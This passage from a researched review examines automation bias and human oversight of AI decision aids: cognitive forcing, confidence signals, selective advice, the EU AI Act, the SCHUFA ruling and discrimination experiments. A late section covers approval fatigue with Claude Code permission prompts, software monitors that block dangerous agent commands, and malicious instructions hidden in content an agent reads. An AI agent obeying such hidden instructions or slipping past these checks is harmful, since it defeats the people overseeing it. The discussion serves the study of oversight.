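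A third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, seems to have increased over-reliance. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer at least 63 per cent of the time, compared with at most 31 per cent when GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis. This is surprising, because doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

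### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept output. It addresses a different problem from explanations, since a clear explanation is no use to someone who does not read it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions:

- **Decide first:** people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it.
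- **Wait:** the AI's answer appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** people saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. The table shows how well people picked that ingredient.

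| | No AI | AI's answer and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those pictures fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The hotline pop-up led to the same kind of trade-off. Even with forcing, people did much worse on pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which to use.

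Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these two differences were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence of a conflict between user satisfaction and performance. A company that chooses a design by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that increases over-reliance.

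Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for participants with high and low need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group. The rise in the low group, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant. When only the choice of ingredient was scored, both groups gained about the same. The evidence that cognitive forcing is more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort is therefore mixed.

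Deciding before seeing the AI's output may also lead people to defend the opinion they have just formed, as the child welfare teams in Douglas County seem to have done.

### Confidence signals and nudges

A design can tell people where to look instead of making them check everything. Qazi and colleagues tried this after their earlier trial, in which planted errors misled trained physicians. In the follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

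Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a nudge, a cue that steers people without limiting their choices. It had two parts. The first was an accuracy anchor, a figure for how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

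- **Red:** below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- **Orange:** above its usual accuracy but below 100 per cent.
- **Green:** 100 per cent, with a standard safety warning still on the screen.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is statistically significant, but it could be very small or quite large. All the physicians had completed at least 10 hours of training in using language models, so the nudge provided a benefit that training had not.

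The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely because it varied from case to case, while the anchor gave the same figure every time and almost certainly overstated the accuracy of the recommendations, half of which were wrong. The traffic light also gave physicians new evidence, in effect a second opinion from other models, so they may have scored higher because they had more information rather than less bias. The main score combines all six patients, so it does not separate rejecting wrong recommendations from accepting right ones.

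### What happens when the signal is wrong?

A confidence signal can itself cause automation bias, because people may stop checking whatever it marks as safe. Suppose physicians accept 60 per cent of wrong recommendations when they see no colours, but with colours they accept 30 per cent of those marked red for low confidence and 80 per cent of those marked green for high confidence.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Accepted despite red | Accepted with green | Total accepted |
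|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| 40 of 100 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| 20 of 100 | 6 | 64 | 70 |

In this example, the signal does more harm than good if it catches fewer than 40 per cent of the errors. The numbers are invented, but radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment did miss far more cancers when an AI had labelled the X-ray "normal".

Planted errors probably make a signal like this look better than it would be in a hospital. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations themselves, so a language model that could produce the right diagnosis could also detect that something was wrong. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one because they learn from similar text. Their agreement would then not be independent evidence, and the light could be green when the recommendation is wrong. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT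 made itself.

Even an accurate confidence figure may not be the most useful one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an AI's confidence should fit with the user's own confidence as well as be right on average. A 70 per cent figure can be correct across all patients but too high for the patients a doctor already has doubts about, and she cannot tell this from the number.

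Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found signs that people do better when an AI appears more confident than it is. This could help if people otherwise give the AI too little weight. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds and gives the AI half the weight it deserves. If its evidence should multiply the odds by 6, a designer could show her a factor of 36, which she would treat as 6. But a colleague who gives the AI full weight would end up 97 per cent sure instead of 86 per cent. Users who discovered the exaggeration would also have reason to distrust the system.

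### Showing less detail

Showing a simpler signal can provide some of the same benefit without misleading anyone. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing a detailed score with a statement of whether the score is above or below the point at which the decision should change.

People can sometimes decide better with less information. Suppose a bank should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay on time, and its AI already uses everything in the application. A loan officer thinks an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of repaying on time, and the AI's score is 60 per cent. She should follow the score, but she averages the two figures, gets 45 per cent and refuses the loan. Now suppose the screen shows only that the score is above 50 per cent, and she knows that 80 per cent of such applicants repay on time. She averages 30 and 80, gets 55 per cent and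 approves the loan.

The simpler signal can also cause mistakes. If she puts another applicant at 10 per cent and the AI's score is 95, she averages the two when she sees the full score, gets 52.5 per cent and approves. With the simpler signal, she averages 10 and 80, gets 45 per cent and refuses. Whether people gain overall depends on which kind of case is more common.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested simplified AI scores with 149 US loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed real applications from a lender that knew whether the applicants had later repaid on time. When they saw only whether the AI's score was above 50 per cent, they were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7 per cent faster than with the full score. They were also 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Cut-offs of 30 and 70 per cent worked less well, so the benefit depends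 on choosing the right cut-off. A vague label such as "high risk" does not have this advantage, because the reader does not know what cut-off it represents.

Unlike cognitive forcing, this design appealed to many users. Over half of the specialists preferred a simple signal or no AI to the full score. But AI help improved men's accuracy almost four times as much as women's, even though both groups were about equally accurate without it.

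The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best policy was to follow the AI every time. The 4-point gain closed 40 per cent of the gap to that policy, leaving them about 6 points short. But someone with contextual information may need the full score. For example, a hotline worker who has just heard about a new injury should treat a family just below the cutoff differently from one far below it, and a two-level signal would not show the difference.

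Simplifying therefore requires a good guess about how people will interpret what remains. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly concludes that the best design for systems that highlight selected facts depends on how the user interprets those facts.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also withhold its recommendation when the person is likely to do better alone, as *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) suggests. This is a milder step than assigning whole cases to a person or an AI. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that giving people AI predictions had a negligible benefit.

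Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice selectively. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the chance that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of release before trial. After a person gave an estimate, a model trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment predicted whether a risk algorithm's estimate would be more accurate. The system showed the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted that it would be. The model was right 74 per cent of the time, and the system gave advice on 37 per cent of the estimates.

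The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. To count errors, the researchers treated estimates above 30 per cent as "high risk".

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted it exactly | Rated low risk but broke the terms | Rated high risk but kept the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% | 53% |
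| Every time | 0.770 | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| When likely to help | 0.781 | 74% | 51% | 23% |

Selective advice scored modestly better than constant advice, but it has a drawback, shown in the fourth column. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would break the terms. Compared with constant advice, selective advice would lead people to overlook about 29 more of those 300, and to wrongly rate about 106 fewer of the other 700 as high risk. Whether a court would consider this an improvement may depend on whether it cares more about preventing crime or avoiding unnecessary detention.

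People paid much more attention to advice when it was rare. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and think people get used to advice that is always there. People adopted randomly timed advice almost as often as well-timed advice, so they seem to have been responding mainly to how rare the advice was. If a system gave advice at the wrong moments, the same effect could increase over-reliance.

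Constant advice also changed people's own first estimates. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped giving zero themselves. People who never saw it gave zero in 10.5 per cent of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than usual. People given selective advice still gave some estimates of zero. However, the participants were not judges, and professionals may be less willing to give an estimate before every piece of advice.

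### What training has and has not changed

AI literacy courses aim to correct people's mental models before they use a system, and there is some evidence that this kind of information helps. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a short video on how language models work made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Stating an explanation's limits also helped people see what they could not learn from it.

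It is less clear whether a training course changes what professionals do when a particular answer is wrong. Planted errors misled trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Neither that trial nor the later traffic-light trial had an untrained comparison group.

Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The exercise could let students make mistakes without putting patients at risk. To measure the lecture's effect, a school would also have to give the exercise to students who had not heard the lecture.

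Dreyfuss and Hoong review several decades of research on biases in general and conclude that training mostly fails unless it is very extensive, such as a course in statistics, and that any benefits tend to stay within the subject taught. Attempts to teach people not to double count related evidence have had limited success. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which cognitive forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand did. Schwartz and colleagues likewise doubt that being aware of a bias is enough to control it.

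### Tests over weeks and in real work

None of these experiments followed people for weeks while they used a design in their jobs. Bansal and colleagues' tasks and the cognitive forcing experiment each took about 15 minutes. The loan specialists worked for about an hour, and physicians in the traffic light trial for about 75 minutes. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. The professionals in these experiments also knew that their decisions would not affect a real borrower or patient.

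The 16-month child protection trial in Colorado and the Douglas County study both involved real families, but neither compared different ways of showing workers the score. They therefore cannot settle whether workers should see it before or after forming a view.

These designs could work better or worse as people keep using them. With practice and feedback, people may learn when a warning deserves attention. They may also get used to the warnings, as Noti and Chen suspect they do with constant advice. A 30-second wait might make the hotline worker think about each of her first few calls. Over forty calls, the waits would take 20 minutes of her day, and she might start using them to read the next file.

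## Can human oversight catch a system's mistakes?

Organisations often give a person the job of catching a system's mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so having a person approve each decision is not enough.

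### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer must have an action available that would prevent the harm, know when to take it, control her own behaviour, and want to prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives tiredness and drunkenness as examples of losing that control.

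The hardest part of reviewing a decision aid's output is usually knowing when to intervene. The reviewer needs information the system lacks or an independent way to check the output. When their tool showed wrong scores, the hotline workers in Allegheny County could rely on the call they had heard and open the original records. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real did not check them independently.

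The overseer also needs time. Hindi reports in *Green* (2025) that Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, describes overseers as often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. She needs the authority to change the decision herself and a reason to disagree with the system. If her manager treats every override as a delay and nobody notices the errors she lets through, it is safer for her to agree.

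### Two weeks of benefit claims

Suppose a council officer has 400 minutes a day to review a system's recommendations on 100 housing benefit claims, or four minutes for each. The system gets 5 in every 100 claims wrong, usually because the rent on the form is out of date.

If she rereads the form, she finds 20 per cent of the errors and overrides 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. If she calls the landlord, which takes ten minutes, she finds 80 per cent of the errors and overrides 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. But she has time to call landlords on only 40 claims a day, and must approve the other 60 unread. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims, or ten working days.

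| What the officer does | Errors caught, out of 50 | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Rereads every form | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| Calls about 400 random claims | 16 | 4 | 38 |
| Calls about 400 claims flagged as doubtful, which include 40 of the errors | 32 | 4 | 22 |

Rereading the forms is worse than no review. The officer has only 50 chances to correct an error but 950 chances to overrule a correct recommendation, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds more errors than she corrects. Spending more time on the same form would not help much.

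Calling about every claim would take two and a half officers. Flagging doubtful claims needs fewer staff, but it works only if the flagged claims are the ones that contain errors.

The council could also undermine the best of these arrangements by limiting her authority. If each override required a 20-minute meeting with a supervisor, the meetings for her 36 overrides would take 12 hours, nearly two of her ten working days, which would give her a reason to let doubtful claims through.

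### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. It requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

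Providers must also help overseers stay aware that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, although reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct output. Being aware of a bias may not change much, as NIST warned in its 2022 publication.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can describe automation bias in a manual, but the council decides whether its officer reviews 40 claims a day or 100. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not specify how many cases one person can review.

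Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could cover police searches like those that led to the wrongful arrests in the United States.

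None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates the following July:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, education and essential services.
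- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

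### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. If only a lender's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would only be preparation for that decision, and Article 22 would not cover it.

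The court rejected this view because it would leave a gap in people's protection. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. Article 22 still allows exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent.

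The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how people use it, which is harder to evade than a rule based only on whether a person was involved. But it doesn't distinguish reliance from over-reliance. A bank that follows a very accurate score in nearly every case draws strongly on it, and may be making good decisions. If the bank told its staff to depart from the score more often, it might escape the ruling, but applicants would benefit only if staff did so in the right cases. The officer who rereads forms, for example, regularly overrides the system and makes its decisions worse.

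### Can oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Green raises a more fundamental objection to oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security.

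Green also argues that oversight shifts blame. Suppose the housing system wrongly recommends stopping someone's benefit and the officer approves it. The company can say that it supplied only a recommendation, and the council can say that its officer made the decision. But the officer had only four minutes and a form that did not show the error. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem, an illusion of control in which overseers have responsibility but no power to prevent harm.

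Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

People do sometimes catch a system's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars, child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice, and chatbot users who spotted false statements. The chatbot example is weak because nobody counted the false statements that users missed. The evidence from child protection is better, and the Colorado trial suggests that teams free to depart from a score can use it to reduce harm to children.

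The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It concludes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

The successes are evidence against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's point about blame still applies wherever an organisation appoints a reviewer without finding out whether she can detect errors. Child welfare workers had information their tool lacked, and an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers will have such information. Both sides would want the council to test whether its officer can detect errors before relying on her.

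### Professionals and a discriminatory system

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human resources and banking professionals would correct a system that discriminated.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work performance. They also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to return to the lender, as a measure of how reliably they would repay a loan.

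In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that person had returned.

One group of 460 professionals had no AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned the last group that relying on their system could lead them to discriminate.

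The warning did not make the professionals more selective. They followed both systems equally, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Yet the systems affected whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

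A system can change how a group fares even if reviewers reject its advice almost half the time. Suppose a system that favours men changes 50 of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, so 50 women lose a job. If each reviewer makes 12 of those choices, none can see this from her own decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. But the models were trained on data from the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between, so the gain might be smaller with new applicants. A professional might also have had a good reason to give up some pay, since the generic system discriminated.

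The researchers also report that people followed the generic system more often when it favored the same group they did. This alone does not show that the system influenced them, because someone who prefers men will often agree with a system that favors men, even if she ignores it. Personal preferences affected choices about as much with either system as without one.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They had the authority to disagree in the experiment, but many might lack a reason to do so at work.

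In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, by contrast, participants reproduced the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They chose three of five candidates, and the four qualified ones had equal credentials, so following the AI's advice may have been the easiest way to choose among them. In both experiments, having a person make the final choice did not prevent discrimination.

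### Approving the actions of AI agents

Oversight becomes more repetitive when people supervise AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running commands or changing files. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code long prompted users to approve such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

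Two other company publications, both from Anthropic, show how people supervise the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers responses to individual requests.

| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
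| Began with permission requests switched off | 25% of sessions |
| Approved all actions automatically | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove over-reliance. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9 per cent. People can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate for plans does not prove that users read them more carefully.

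Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a coding task. At one point, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, in which software checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 per cent). The testers caught only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so adding human approval of every command would have raised detection only to 89.6 per cent.

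Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. The comparison also does not show how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests do not keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation that auto mode can resist malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads.

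Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise the agent, and argues that people do not need to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. This is plausible, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many errors users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

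Interrupting also comes too late once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions taken through its public programming interface are irreversible. Asking for approval only in those cases would produce far fewer requests, and people might read them more carefully, as Noti and Chen's participants did with rare advice. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which protects users even when nobody is paying attention.

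### What an organisation can measure

An organisation can test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their normal work and counting how many of the errors they catch. It has to remove these errors before they affect anyone. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices an absurd rent figure may still miss one that is a year out of date. They should also be rare, because reviewers are likely to check more carefully when they see many errors.

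A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 72 per cent.

A reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on detection, so the organisation also needs to measure override accuracy, the share of overrides that correct an error. The officer's override accuracy is 34 per cent when she rereads forms (10 of 29) and 89 per cent when she calls about doubtful claims (32 of 36). A colleague could measure this by rechecking a random sample of her decisions without knowing what she or the system had decided. The sample should include approvals, because errors she missed would otherwise stay hidden.

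Time per case can show whether the reviewer had enough time to check it, but an average can mislead. The officer spends an average of four minutes per claim whether she rereads every form or makes 40 calls and approves 60 claims unread. The spread of times would reveal the difference. An expert may recognise a simple case quickly, so the organisation should compare review times with detection rates before treating short reviews as careless.

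Someone also has to examine the decisions together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed only across many choices. If reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session, the organisation can shorten sessions or reduce the caseload. If they miss errors even with plenty of time, they probably need another source of information, such as the landlord's phone number.
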